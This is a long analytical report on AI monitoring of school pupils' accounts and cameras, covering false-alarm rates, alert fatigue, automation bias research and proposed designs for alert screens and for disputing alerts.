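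Later figures give a better idea of accuracy. Lurye reports that Gaggle sent the district more than 1,200 alerts in ten months and that school officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including more than 200 false alarms from homework. The positive predictive value was therefore a little over a third, well above the 15% in the invented school. Even so, reviewing the alerts at 15 minutes each would have taken staff about 300 hours, nearly 200 of them on non-issues.

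"Non-issue" here means that an official decided there was nothing to pursue. The count of false alarms therefore includes any real concerns that officials closed in a hurry and omits any mistaken alerts they accepted. The figures also don't measure how many children Gaggle missed. In *Gaggle audits by Kansas' USD 497*, Budington asked for any records of audits of the software's effectiveness or bias, and the district replied in 2024 that it had none. It could supply only a summary of alert numbers by category. The district forwarded the request to Gaggle, which declined to answer fully because of concerns about intellectual property.

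Other records have been harder to obtain. Current and former students are suing the district over the surveillance. Schneider (2026) reports in *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit* that a federal judge ordered the district to pay more than $113,000 of the students' legal fees because it had violated the state's open records law.

### How frequent false alarms change people's responses

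The *cry-wolf effect* is the tendency to respond less to an alarm that has often been false. The evidence cited here comes from outside schools. *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate*, a 2020 paper on hospital software, traces the idea of alert fatigue to aviation and nuclear work, where false alarms were common. The closest comparison is medicine, where doctors dismiss most of the many warnings that prescribing software shows them. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*, a systematic review, puts the override rate for allergy warnings at over 90%. At two large academic medical centres, the rate rose from 83.3% in 2004 to 87.6% in 2013.

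A high override rate does not by itself show alert fatigue. If nine warnings in ten are irrelevant, a doctor who reads every one carefully will still override 90% of them. To show fatigue, a study would need to find that irrelevant warnings make people less likely to respond to the relevant ones.

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested two explanations of alert fatigue. One was overload, where people receive more alerts than they have the time or attention to sort. The other was desensitisation, where people respond less to an alert because they have seen it for months. The data covered 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City, who received about 1.3 million reminders (such as for vaccinations and tests) and 326,000 drug warnings between January 2010 and June 2013.

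Each additional reminder that clinicians received per appointment was associated with a 30% lower acceptance rate, equivalent to a fall from 20% to 14%. Acceptance was also 10% lower for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient in the same year. The number of patients a clinician saw made no detectable difference, and the response to six newly introduced reminders did not decline over time. These results favour overload over habituation as the explanation for lower acceptance, and they suggest that designers should remove uninformative alerts before redesigning old ones to look new.

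The study compared clinicians with one another, so it can't prove that extra reminders caused the lower acceptance. Clinicians with more reminders also tend to have sicker patients, which Ancker and colleagues could adjust for only roughly. In contrast, clinicians who received more drug warnings accepted more reminders. Earlier research summarised in the paper is also mixed. A systematic review found no relationship between the number of alerts and the share overridden, but in a study of alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial, the response rate fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

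*Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* gives a second-hand account of a more direct test. A large academic medical centre found that its doctors received an average of 48 alerts per admission and that 92% were clinically insignificant. It made the alert criteria more selective, which cut the volume by 75%, and doctors accepted a larger share of the alerts that remained. The higher acceptance rate doesn't show whether the 12 remaining alerts per admission included all of the roughly four that were clinically significant.

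A DSL probably won't dismiss a possible suicide note as readily as a doctor dismisses a flu vaccine reminder, so schools can learn little from the size of these effects. But there is no obvious reason for the direction to differ in schools. Ancker and colleagues cite well-established findings from other workplaces that people respond less to an alarm once they have learned, consciously or not, that it is unreliable, and school staff can learn this too.

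### Ignoring low-severity alerts and obeying high-severity ones

Severity labels can produce both alert fatigue and automation bias in the same person, although the two seem like opposite faults. Suppose the invented school's 117 alerts include 12 labelled "high", 8 of them real, and 105 labelled "low", 10 of them real. After a few months the DSL has a fair idea of these odds. When a "low" alert arrives, she expects a false alarm, such as biology homework, and closes it after a glance. A "high" alert comes by phone from a caller who sounds worried, so she does what the label calls for.

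If she always did this, she would be right about 103 of the 117 alerts, or 88%. She would also dismiss 10 of the 18 children with a real concern and act on all 4 of the false "high" alerts. Her accuracy would be high because so many of the alerts are false ones marked "low", which she would be right to dismiss. She would see no reason in her daily work to change. The false "high" alerts would do little to weaken her trust, since she might see one every week or so among others that were real.

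Nobody appears to have measured this pattern in schools, though the Allegheny hotline staff may have stopped considering the score once they saw the "mandatory" label. According to the review of allergy warnings, fatigue from one type of alert may also spread to others. If so, too many "low" alerts could eventually weaken the response to "high" ones, and school staff might go from trusting alerts too much to trusting them too little.

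On 1 December 2023, an alert about threatening language in a student's email account led to a brief lockdown at Free State High School in Lawrence. Officials then determined that nobody had made a threat, and the district said the system had "worked as intended". Locking the doors before checking may be right when an attack is possible, but acting first would be a poor rule for every "high" alert, particularly because alerts have led to arrests and compulsory psychiatric examinations, as Lurye documents.

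Telling this DSL to take every alert seriously would make her defer even more to the 12 "high" ones. The school should reduce the "low" alerts to a number she can read, and set aside time to check a "high" alert whenever the danger is not too urgent.

### Ways to reduce the volume, and what they cost

A school can start with the hours its staff have for reviewing alerts. Before launch, it can run the tool for a few weeks without notifying the full contact list, count the alerts each possible threshold would produce, and multiply each count by the time a proper review takes. One trained person still has to read the alerts during the trial, because a school that has collected a suicidal message can't leave it unread. If no acceptable threshold fits the available hours, senior leaders have to find more hours or record that they have accepted more misses. The supply of mental health counsellors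 is also a limit. RAND's Benjamin Boudreaux told reporters, in an article carried by Newsday, that more alerts will not improve suicide prevention in a school that has too few.

A school can set a different threshold for each category of alert. It might accept many false alarms about suicide and very few about swearing, or turn some categories off. When the Lawrence school district replaced Gaggle with a cheaper product, ManagedMethods, in 2025, it limited monitoring to self-harm, violent or threatening content and inappropriate images, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *School district replaces Gaggle with new monitoring software without board vote* (2025). Gaggle had also checked for signs of drug use and cyberbullying. Narrower monitoring should mean fewer alerts, but a pupil who writes about taking drugs may no longer trigger one.

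Some alerts should go to other staff. Education Week (2026) reports that 95% of the queries deflected by one vendor's controls on AI tools came from pupils trying to get the AI to do their schoolwork. Alerts about these queries shouldn't be in the DSL's queue, though a teacher may want to see them.

Severity tiers save time only if staff can safely leave the lower tier for later. According to definitions the Lawrence district gave Budington, Gaggle's non-urgent tier included cyberbullying and references to suicide or self-harm without evidence of an imminent threat. An alert about a child who has been thinking about suicide for months could easily be in that tier. These alerts can wait until morning, but someone needs to read them at a fixed time each school day, and the Department for Education's minimum of a weekly report seems too slow for them. More tiers would mean more borderline decisions,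 so two or three are probably enough.

Grouping is useful where one pupil or one piece of work triggers many alerts. If a pupil edits the same essay on four evenings, the DSL could see one entry with four dates. If 25 pupils trigger alerts about the same assignment, she could see that they are in one class. The clinical findings on repeats support grouping, but a fourth message about hopelessness in a fortnight may be the most informative one, unlike a fourth reminder about the same vaccine, which adds little. To avoid hiding a real disclosure among essay drafts, the software should keep every item visible inside the group and send a new alert if the severity rises or a different kind of concern appears.

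Homework caused 200 or more false alarms in Lawrence, so suppressing alerts about known coursework would remove a large source of them. Lawrence Public Schools' *Gaggle Frequently Asked Questions* states that no further investigation is needed when a pupil uses words associated with bullying in narrative writing or research. But staff have to take the time to open an alert before they know that this is the explanation. A teacher could instead register a topic beforehand, such as a unit on the Holocaust, and the software could lower the severity of matching alerts until the unit ends.

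However, pupils sometimes express real distress in schoolwork. A rule that suppressed every alert from Leah's English folder would have hidden her diary entry from staff, who would then have had no prompt to ask why she had chosen Eva Smith. Lowering an alert's severity is safer than suppressing it because somebody still reads the text. Schools occasionally have other reasons to exempt work entirely. In an April 2024 article republished by Best of SNO, student journalists in Lawrence described how the district agreed to stop monitoring their work after five months of objections about press freedom. When work is exempt, staff have to rely on teachers and friends to notice a problem in it, as they did before the software was introduced.

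### Vendor review before delivery

Some vendors employ people to remove false alarms before they reach the school. In a letter to three US senators, Gaggle (2021) said that one reviewer reads a flagged item and the surrounding text and discards the item if it seems harmless, and that a second reviewer categorizes whatever is left and decides how urgent it is. In *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth*, O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss (2025) examined the websites of 14 monitoring companies in the first half of 2024 and found that only six reported having a human review team.

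McIntosh-Goldman (2025) writes in *Unlocking Student Safety*, a post on Gaggle's blog, that the company's human reviewers pass on less than 3% of AI-flagged content to schools, "resulting in 40x fewer alerts than AI-only monitoring". But Gaggle's *2025 Student Safety Report* (2025) gives 8.7 million human-reviewed items and 482,203 incidents sent to districts for the 2024–25 school year. That is about 5.5%, or roughly 18 times fewer incidents than reviewed items. Both figures could be accurate, because the blog post appeared before the school year ended and the company may count "alerts" and "incidents" differently. A buyer should still ask which figure applies to its contract.

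Neither figure shows that the reviewers discard the right items. Discarding 97% of the flagged content at random would reduce the volume just as much. Gaggle wrote in its letter that one purpose of its review team is to prevent false alerts, yet Lawrence officials judged almost two-thirds of the alerts they received to be non-issues. The reviewers may have judged reasonably from what they could see, since a stranger reading an essay about a hard year may not know that it is a college application. The review saves the school time, but the school can't dispute what the reviewers discard, and staff may find an alert harder to doubt if they know two people have already looked at it. Before buying, a school could ask to see a sample of discarded items from its own pupils.

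### Alerts outside school hours

Staff have the least time and information to review alerts that arrive at night. O'Daffer and colleagues found that 12 of the 14 companies reported monitoring pupils around the clock, so a school that buys such a product has to decide who will answer alerts at 2 a.m. The simplest rule is to send only urgent alerts immediately and hold the rest until the next school day, as Lawrence's superintendent proposed after the first few weeks. The school then depends heavily on the vendor's severity label, because an urgent alert mislabelled "low" on Friday evening will wait until Monday.

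A rota of trained staff lets someone from the school judge urgent alerts, provided that they have access to pupils' records and time off afterwards. If nobody answers, the decision may pass to the police. Gaggle said in its 2021 letter that its team would ask the police for a welfare check if three attempts to reach the school's contacts had failed and a child's life appeared to be in imminent danger. Making alerts easier to answer at night can also weaken privacy. Newsday reports that Gaggle leaves its links to flagged material open without a login for 72 hours so that staff can respond quickly from their phones.

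Schools can also have the vendor handle urgent alerts outside school hours. Gaggle (2026) announced a service in which its own staff assess these alerts while schools are closed. If a pupil seems to be in immediate danger, its crisis counsellors contact a parent or guardian, and the school hears about it on the next school day. This would relieve exhausted principals, and a trained counsellor may handle the call better than a principal woken at night. But the counsellor has never met the child and may not know what is in the school's file. McIntosh-Goldman lists "My mother hit me again" among the messages that deserve an immediate alert, and calling that child's mother could make things worse. Gaggle says that districts can customise the service, so before it starts, a district should specify which alerts must never go to a parent first and who should receive them instead.

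## Designing the alert screen so that staff form their own judgement

In an invented case, fifteen-year-old Daniel is writing an essay about *Romeo and Juliet* on a school laptop. The monitoring software flags one sentence: "She would rather die than wake up to a life where nobody is on her side." The DSL at his school sees a red banner reading "HIGH RISK: SUICIDE", along with Daniel's name, the figure "94% confidence" and a single button, "Escalate now". She has to click a small link to read the sentence. To disagree with the alert, she has to close the window and write to the vendor.

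Even a DSL with plenty of time could easily press that button, because she has a verdict in front of her and nothing to weigh it against. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of computer-assisted fact-checking, divides remedies for over-reliance into those that encourage people to consider the evidence themselves and those that help them understand how the system works and how reliable it is. An alert screen can use both. The experiments on these remedies come from outside school safeguarding, and most tested members of the public on low-stakes tasks. They are a better guide to which features are worth trying than to how much difference a feature would make in a school.

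### The pupil's words before the software's verdict

The DSL needs to see the flagged sentence with the paragraphs around it, the title of the document and the time Daniel typed it. Otherwise she can only judge the label. In Daniel's essay, the next lines are "People say she should have waited. They don't know what it's like." The title makes a false alarm likely, but these lines make one a little less likely. For a camera alert, staff need to see the whole frame, with the seconds before and after it, rather than a close crop of the supposed gun.

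Highlighting the flagged words saves time but can narrow what people read. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, note that people can often judge a highlighted passage or image by eye, but that tired users may look only at the highlighted parts. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a paper on judging tutors' feedback, cites earlier findings that highlights reduce mental effort and help people assess whether the software is right, but also that misleading visual cues often persuade people more than errors in text do. A pale highlight on Daniel's sentence is probably harmless if the rest of the page is just as easy to read. A red box around an umbrella in a corridor is riskier, because it suggests a weapon before anyone has looked properly.

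The screen could also show Daniel's words to the DSL and ask what she makes of them before it reveals the severity label. This is *cognitive forcing*, a design feature that makes people think before accepting advice. Doctors already used checklists and diagnostic pauses for this purpose when Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos applied the idea to advice from AI in *To Trust or to Think* (2021).

In the study, 199 people recruited online looked at pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient highest in carbohydrate and chose a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI gave advice that was right three-quarters of the time. When it was wrong, it named an ingredient that was not the main source of carbohydrate. In some conditions, participants saw the advice and an explanation immediately. In the three forcing designs, they had to choose first and then revise, click a button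 to see the advice, or wait 30 seconds for it. In another condition, they received no advice.

When the advice was wrong, participants who saw it straight away picked the ingredient it named 64% of the time, compared with 48% for those using a forcing design. With forcing, correct picks rose from 8% to 27%. But people given no advice were right 49% of the time on the same questions, so forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to bad advice. On a stricter measure, which also required the right replacement, correct answers rose from 3% to 9%, but over-reliance fell from 30% to 26%, a difference that could easily have been due to chance.

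Forcing made almost no difference to accuracy across all the questions (57% against 56% for picking the ingredient). Since it helped participants when the AI was wrong, it probably made them slightly less accurate when the AI was right. A rough calculation from the published averages puts their accuracy in those cases at 67% with forcing and 72% without. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), by Vasconcelos and colleagues, also criticises forcing for reducing reliance on correct advice. Forcing might therefore help a DSL catch more false alarms but also lead them to doubt a few more real concerns.

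A later test, *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), was less encouraging. It gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI-generated plan and draft, and planted errors in three of them. One group answered questions about the assumptions behind the plan, another considered what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a control group did neither. The abstract reports that the assumptions questions "most effectively reduced overreliance". They reduced it compared with the what-if questions, but neither type of question differed significantly from having no questions. In an adjusted analysis, the odds of accurate feedback in the assumptions group were less than half those in the control group.

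Asking for a view first also carries a risk. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) warns that experts may pay less attention to advice once they have put effort into deciding without it. A DSL who has just recorded "schoolwork" might ignore a correct "high" label. However, several studies in Ziadeh and Knoche's survey found more appropriate reliance and more accurate decisions when people formed a view first. Together, the experiments justify trying a quick first view, but a school should not count on it to prevent commission errors. None of Buçinca and colleagues' three designs clearly beat the others, but recording a view seems more useful in a school than a timed wait because it leaves a record to compare with the outcome.

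### The reason for the flag

An alert usually includes an explanation of why the software raised it. In Daniel's case, this could be a pointer, such as "matched the phrase 'rather die'", or a fluent paragraph about hopelessness and isolation. The DSL can check the pointer against the essay in a few seconds. The paragraph sounds like a colleague's professional opinion, but the software may have written it from that phrase alone.

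Fluent explanations can make over-reliance worse. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier work in which people given long written explanations tended to believe plausible ones without closely checking their accuracy or logic. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, participants who were immediately shown wrong advice with an explanation picked the right ingredient only 8% of the time. Clinicians may do little better. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes a study of 457 clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure, in which biased AI advice with explanations lowered their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points. The explanations failed to help the clinicians notice the bias, but this figure does not show that they caused the drop, since biased advice alone might have lowered accuracy as much.

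Explanations are more likely to help when they make checking easier. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people accept advice unchecked when checking takes more effort than it seems to be worth. If so, "matched 'rather die' in a document called *Romeo and Juliet* essay" should help, but a paragraph that takes longer to check than the essay takes to read should not. *AI Knows Best?* also cites evidence that people question the software more when its visual and written explanations conflict. If the software highlights a sentence about Juliet but its written explanation refers to "the pupil's wish to die", the DSL can see that something is wrong.

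A good explanation of the flag covers only one possibility. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Tim Miller argues that existing forms of cognitive forcing explain the machine's choice but don't help people with the alternatives. He proposes that software should help people examine several hypotheses without recommending one. For Daniel, the screen could list facts relevant to each reading, such as the set text and the shift from "she" to "they don't know what it's like". These facts need to come from the document or the school's records, because if the software writes a persuasive case for each reading, the DSL has to question both.

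### The severity label and its colour

A "high" label is in effect a recommendation, and recommendations can change how much evidence people require. *Signal detection theory*, a method for analysing decisions made under uncertainty, separates this from how well people distinguish real cases from false ones. It uses two rates. For a DSL, H is the share of real concerns that she treats as real, and F is the share of false alarms that she treats as real. Then:

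sensitivity (d′) = Z(H) − Z(F)

decision criterion (c) = −½ × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Higher sensitivity means a staff member is better at telling real concerns from false alarms. A lower criterion means she needs less evidence to treat an alert as real.

The invented school of 2,000 pupils had 18 real alerts and 99 false ones in a month. If its DSL treats 80% of the real ones and 20% of the false ones as real, she acts on about 14 real concerns and 20 false alarms. Her sensitivity is about 1.7 and her criterion is 0. Suppose a redesigned screen raises these rates to 88% and 31%. She then acts on about 16 real concerns and 31 false alarms. Her sensitivity is still about 1.7, so she is no better at judging alerts, but her criterion has fallen to −0.34.

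Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found a shift of about this size. They gave 290 people in the UK sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present. Some had no help. Others received a recommendation that was right 70% of the time, either alone, with an explanation, or with tools for exploring other interpretations. A final group received no recommendation but could explore the evidence and its uncertainty, which the researchers call a hypothesis-driven approach.

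Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. But all three groups that saw a recommendation had a lower criterion than the unaided group, by 0.19 for the recommendation alone, 0.34 with an explanation and 0.21 with the exploration tools. The hypothesis-driven group's criterion was close to the unaided group's. People who knew more about the task were more sensitive, but their knowledge had no detectable effect on their criterion.

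A lower criterion may be acceptable in safeguarding. In the invented school, it means helping one or two more children but raising about eleven more false alarms, which many DSLs would accept. But the school should make that choice deliberately, knowing the harm an unnecessary call home or police visit can do. The experiment also differed greatly from safeguarding work. Its participants solved word puzzles with no child involved, and the AI could answer either "present" or "absent", whereas an alert always claims that something may be wrong.

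The result for the exploration tools is still a useful warning to designers, because the criterion fell even though people could examine alternatives. A panel of other explanations under a red banner may not undo the banner's effect. It seems better to hide the severity label until the DSL has read the text, although she may guess it anyway, since a phone call at 9.40 in the evening implies "high". The software still needs severity to decide which alerts come first.

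The argument for using colour sparingly is a reasoned guess. Staff learn very little from the colour if half the alerts are red, and they may be reluctant to disagree with a red alert if red is rare. A school could reserve red for danger within minutes and use a neutral heading such as "Possible self-harm: please read" for everything else. Showing urgency and certainty separately would also help, because an alert can need attention tonight even though it is probably wrong, and "HIGH RISK" does not convey that.

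### Confidence figures and past accuracy

The "94% confidence" figure is probably a classifier's score for how well the text fits the self-harm category, but Daniel's DSL could reasonably take it to mean that he is very likely to be suicidal. An essay about Juliet's suicide fits that category quite well, so the classifier can correctly identify the subject of the text and still give a misleading impression of the child.

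Experiments give little reason to keep such figures. In one condition tested by Buçinca and colleagues, participants saw the AI's confidence whenever it was uncertain, and they did no better than with an explanation alone. *Engaging with AI* (2025) compared several displays by measuring how much more often people followed an AI when it was right than when it was wrong. Showing confidence levels made people rely on the AI more but did little to help them rely on it at the right times, perhaps because they struggled to relate the levels to its accuracy.

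The tool's record on similar alerts seems more useful. The screen could show it as a count: "Last year staff reviewed 60 self-harm alerts from English essays at this school and found a concern behind 4." This gives the DSL a positive predictive value they can use, and it concerns pupils rather than text categories. A count also shows how much evidence there is, while "7%" could come from 4 alerts in 60 or 400 in 6,000.

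It is unclear whether showing this record would improve decisions. In *Engaging with AI*, people became slightly worse at following the AI only when it was right once they had seen a display of performance, though this could have been chance. Ziadeh and Knoche report that summaries of a model's training and known weaknesses reduced automation bias in some studies and had no effect in others. In a school, the record would also depend on the staff's own past decisions. If they wrongly closed several essay alerts last year, the count of real concerns would be too low and would encourage them to close more. Even an accurate count of 4 in 60 could lead a busy DSL to assume that there is no real concern about Daniel. The screen should therefore show the count only after she has read the essay, with a reminder that some of the real concerns were in schoolwork.

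### What the tool cannot see

The software has processed Daniel's essay, but it has no record of his falling out with his friends last week and no access to what he writes on his own phone. Ziadeh and Knoche recommend that tools which highlight text or images should also show users what the tools can find and what they are likely to miss. They are concerned that people will review only what the software has marked. The recommendation is sensible, though they base it on an argument from the survey rather than on a test.

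The alert screen could help the DSL follow up each gap in the software's information, rather than carry a standard disclaimer that staff would soon stop noticing. Beside the words "The software has read this document only", links could open Daniel's safeguarding record or a message to his English teacher. A camera alert could include the view from the next camera, and a flag based on absences could show which ones have no recorded reason.

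Staff need the same information when there is no alert. The form tutor who was worried about a girl's long sleeves let the matter drop when the dashboard showed nothing. A green tick or "0 concerns" would have reassured him further. A message such as "No alerts from her school account. This does not cover her phone or anything staff have noticed" would at least have reminded him that the dashboard did not include his own observation.

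### The wording of the buttons

If the only button is "Escalate now", a DSL who disagrees has no obvious way to record that. Adding a "Dismiss" button helps, but the word sounds careless, and few people would want it beside their name if the child later came to harm. A "False positive" button has the DSL grading the software when she should be thinking about Daniel, and "Confirm" implies that the alert is correct until she shows otherwise.

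Three buttons of equal size would cover most cases: "Act today", "Find out more" and "No concern found". "Find out more" matters because the text alone often does not settle the question. This button should keep the alert open and prompt the staff member to set a time to return to it, so that staff do not use the button to put off decisions. The three choices should also take similar effort. If escalating an alert takes one click and closing it takes a page of justification, some staff will escalate alerts they do not believe. The Allegheny County software preselects an answer for its highest and lowest scores, but the alert screen should leave every choice unselected.

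These suggestions are reasoned guesses. Ghosh and colleagues' experiment gives indirect evidence that wording matters, since two sets of questions about the same plan led to different rates of over-reliance. It also suggests testing the wording instead of asking staff which they prefer, because participants found the what-if questions more helpful, even though the group given them accepted more faulty drafts than any other.

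### The cost of friction

Extra steps take time. In Benk and Miller's experiment, people took 48.5 seconds per decision in the hypothesis-driven group and 28.9 seconds with a recommendation alone. An extra 20 seconds on each of the invented school's 117 alerts would add just under 40 minutes a month, which is small compared with the 29 hours of review. A real safeguarding decision would probably need more than 20 extra seconds, but the added time seems manageable if the number of alerts is under control.

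Users' dislike of the forcing designs may be the harder problem. Participants in Buçinca and colleagues' study rated these designs as more complex than immediate advice (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). Those who liked or trusted the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. According to *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), people who see the AI's advice first are faster, feel more confident and find the AI more practical. A vendor that picks the screen staff prefer in a pilot could easily pick the one that encourages over-reliance.

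Buçinca and colleagues also found that forcing helped some people more than others. Among participants who enjoy effortful thinking, fully correct answers after wrong advice rose from 2% to 11%. Among the rest, they rose from 3% to 6%, which could have been chance. Both groups improved at picking out the ingredient alone, and the difference between them was less clear there. A DSL at the end of a long day may not want to think hard, even if she usually enjoys it, and if every alert asks for a first view, she will probably start clicking the same answer each time. It makes more sense to ask only when a wrong decision would be serious and there is time to think, such as before anyone contacts a family about a "high" alert.

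Emergencies need a different screen. When a camera may have detected a gun, staff should not have to wait 30 seconds or fill in a form. But people may also rely on the software most when they are short of time. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Stuck on Suggestions* with 28 pathology experts, most of whom had over 15 years' experience. Each expert estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first unaided and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half of the images.

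The AI reduced the typical error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But in 38 of the 560 aided judgements (7%), an expert moved from the right side of a clinical threshold to the wrong side after seeing a wrong estimate. There were 19 of these reversals with the countdown and 19 without, but the final answers were further off with it, by an average of 27.8 points compared with 19.4.

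The experts also showed *anchoring*, which means giving too much weight to information they had been shown. In a statistical model of their final answers, their own earlier estimate had a weight of 0.57 and the AI's estimate had a weight of 0.41 without a countdown. With the countdown, the weights were 0.50 and 0.48, so the AI's estimate counted almost as much as their own.

The 7% figure is a share of all aided judgements, including those where the AI was right, so the chance of giving in to a wrong estimate was higher. But no group made two unaided estimates, so some of the reversals may be ordinary inconsistency between one fortnight and the next. The 38 cases are also too few to rule out that time pressure affects how often reversals happen.

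For a possible weapon, the screen should let staff check the image as quickly as possible. The image could fill the display, with the next camera one tap away and a question such as "What is in the person's hand?" The label and confidence figure can be small or absent. This is a guess based on the anchoring result, since nobody in the study had to decide whether to lock down a school. The screen also has to work on a phone, where staff can miss a later message cancelling the alert.

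### Whether a DSL's expertise protects her

A DSL may be less prone to automation bias than people in online experiments because safeguarding is her own field. Ziadeh and Knoche compared nine studies that found automation bias with four that did not. Of the nine, five recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake or knowledge, and two gave domain experts a task outside their work. The evidence of bias was much weaker where experts did their own kind of task, as they did in all four studies that found no bias.

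The pattern is plausible but rough. The survey's breakdown of the nine studies adds up to ten, and the studies differed in much more than expertise. Online workers are paid to finish quickly, while professionals testing a tool for their own job have a reason to care about the answer. Most of the studies that found bias also asked for predictions, which are harder than judgements about past events. Rosbach and colleagues' pathologists were experts doing a familiar task, and they still gave the AI's estimate nearly as much weight as their own, though the more experienced ones relied on it somewhat less.

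How much this reassures a DSL depends on what she has to do on the screen. She has experience of listening to children, reading their records and talking to the adults who know them. Approving or rejecting a "HIGH RISK" label on a sentence without its context is a different task, closer to what the online workers did. If the screen showed her Daniel's page and gave her a quick way to contact his teacher, handling the alert would be more like her ordinary work. A technician, or a head teacher covering at night, has less of this experience, so a design that works for the DSL may not be enough for them.

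### Daniel's alert on a redesigned screen

The new screen opens with a grey heading, "Possible self-harm: please read", above the relevant page of the essay. The essay's title is visible and the flagged sentence has a pale highlight. Below the page is one question, "What do you make of this?", with the answers "Likely concern", "Unclear" and "Probably schoolwork". A separate button, "Someone may be in danger now", skips the question and brings up the emergency contacts.

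The DSL notices "They don't know what it's like" and chooses "Unclear". The screen then shows the severity label, the matched phrase, the number of past essay alerts and a note that the software has checked only this document. It also links to Daniel's record and his English teacher. She finds nothing worrying in the record, presses "Find out more" and sets a reminder for the next morning, when she can speak to the teacher before deciding whether to talk to Daniel. On the old screen, she might have escalated the alert because of the banner, or closed it after opening the link and seeing Juliet's name. Either way, she could have missed the two lines that made her unsure.

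| Change | Support, all borrowed from outside schools |
|---|---|
| Asking for a first view before showing the verdict | Mixed experiments: Buçinca and colleagues found a benefit from forcing designs, and Ghosh and colleagues found no clear one |
| Holding back the severity label | Some experimental support: Benk and Miller found that recommendations lowered the criterion in word puzzles |
| Giving a short reason that staff can check | Some indirect experimental support from studies of explanations |
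| Removing the confidence figure | Limited experimental support: such figures showed little benefit |
| Showing the school's record on similar alerts | Reasoned guess: the nearest test, in *Engaging with AI*, found no benefit |
| Showing the surrounding text and what the tool cannot see | Reasoned guess, in line with recommendations from Ziadeh and Knoche |
| Using a neutral colour and three equal buttons | Reasoned guess |

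No experiment has tested all these changes together, and their separate effects may not add together. In Ghosh and colleagues' study, people who answered both sets of questions did not do significantly better than people who answered none. That is a reason to ask the DSL one question rather than two.

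## Designing the steps for disputing and cancelling an alert

Daniel's DSL pressed "Find out more" because two lines of his essay left her unsure. She still has to decide what to do about him, record why, and make sure nobody else acts on the original alert. That last step failed at a Maryland high school in October 2025, when armed police handcuffed pupils even though three officials had correctly rejected a gun alert within two minutes.

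### Matching the response to the doubt

A DSL who doubts an alert may feel that she has to either act on it or close it. Usually she can also do something milder, and a mild response needs much less evidence than a drastic one. A simple formula gives the probability, p*, above which a response is worth making:

p* = cost of a needless response ÷ (cost of a needless response + cost of a miss)

To see why, let p be the chance that the concern is real. If the DSL responds, her expected loss is (1 − p) × the loss from a needless response. If she does nothing, her expected loss is p × the loss from missing a real concern. The two are equal when p = p*, and above that point responding has the lower expected loss.

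In this invented example, a needless quiet check, such as reading Daniel's record and asking his teacher about him, does 1 unit of harm, and missing a real concern does 50. The check is then worth making if the chance that the concern is real is above 1 ÷ 51, or about 2%. If a needless police visit does 25 times as much harm as a needless check, the threshold for calling the police is 25 ÷ 75, or about 33%. Only the ratio between the two harms matters, so values of 1 and 2 would give the same threshold as 25 and 50.

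Daniel's screen shows 4 real concerns in 60 essay alerts, or about 7%. That is well above 2% and well below 33%, so by these thresholds her doubt is a good reason not to call the police, but she should still make the check.

The probability, p, must be the chance of the problem that the response is meant to address. Officials in Lawrence found something to pursue in a little over a third of their Gaggle alerts, but sending police to all of those families would be absurd. For a police call, p should be the chance that someone is in immediate danger, which is usually much lower than the chance that there is some concern.

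The formula also compares each response only with doing nothing, but the DSL can choose from several. The table below compares three, using the same harm values (25 for a needless police call). It assumes that a police call about a real concern prevents all 50 units of harm, and that a quiet check leaves 5 because it is slower.

| Chance that the concern is real | Expected cost of closing the alert | Expected cost of a quiet check | Expected cost of a police call |
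|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5 | 1.0 | 24.8 |
| 15% | 7.5 | 1.6 | 21.3 |
| 90% | 45.0 | 4.6 | 2.5 |

At 15%, the police call is worse than closing the alert, and the quiet check is much better than either. The police call becomes better than the check only above about 83%, far higher than the 33% that the simple formula gave. But if a check would come too late to prevent most of the harm, leaving 40 of the 50 units, that threshold falls to about 38%.

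The formula has other weaknesses that are harder to fix with arithmetic. It assumes that responding to a real concern does no damage, but phoning the mother of a child who has written that she hits him could put him in more danger. It also leaves out the time a check takes from other pupils, so at an average of 15%, all 117 monthly alerts in the invented school would deserve a check, even if the DSL did not have 29 hours for them. The person who estimates the harm of a needless police visit is rarely the one the police search. The formula is probably most useful in a planning meeting, where senior leaders can debate the estimates and agree on defaults, so that nobody has to do the sum at 9.40 in the evening.

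### From the decision to the record

A school should name the people who may settle an alert before it switches the software on. For keyboard monitoring in England, these will normally be the designated safeguarding lead (DSL) and a trained deputy. A technician who sees the alert first should pass it on to them, adding any relevant facts, such as that two brothers share the laptop. Under *Keeping children safe in education*, any member of staff can make a referral to children's social care, so a form tutor who is still worried about the pupil can make one even after the DSL has dismissed the alert.

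The three buttons on the redesigned screen lead to five decisions. "No concern found" dismisses the alert, "Act today" usually escalates it, and "Find out more" opens the three choices between dismissal and escalation.

| Decision | When it fits | What has to follow |
|---|---|---|
| Dismiss | Someone has checked an innocent explanation | The software tells everyone who received the alert |
| Lower the severity | The concern may be real but can wait | The alert stays open with a new deadline |
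| Speak to the pupil | The records and the text do not settle the question | A named adult speaks to the pupil by an agreed time |
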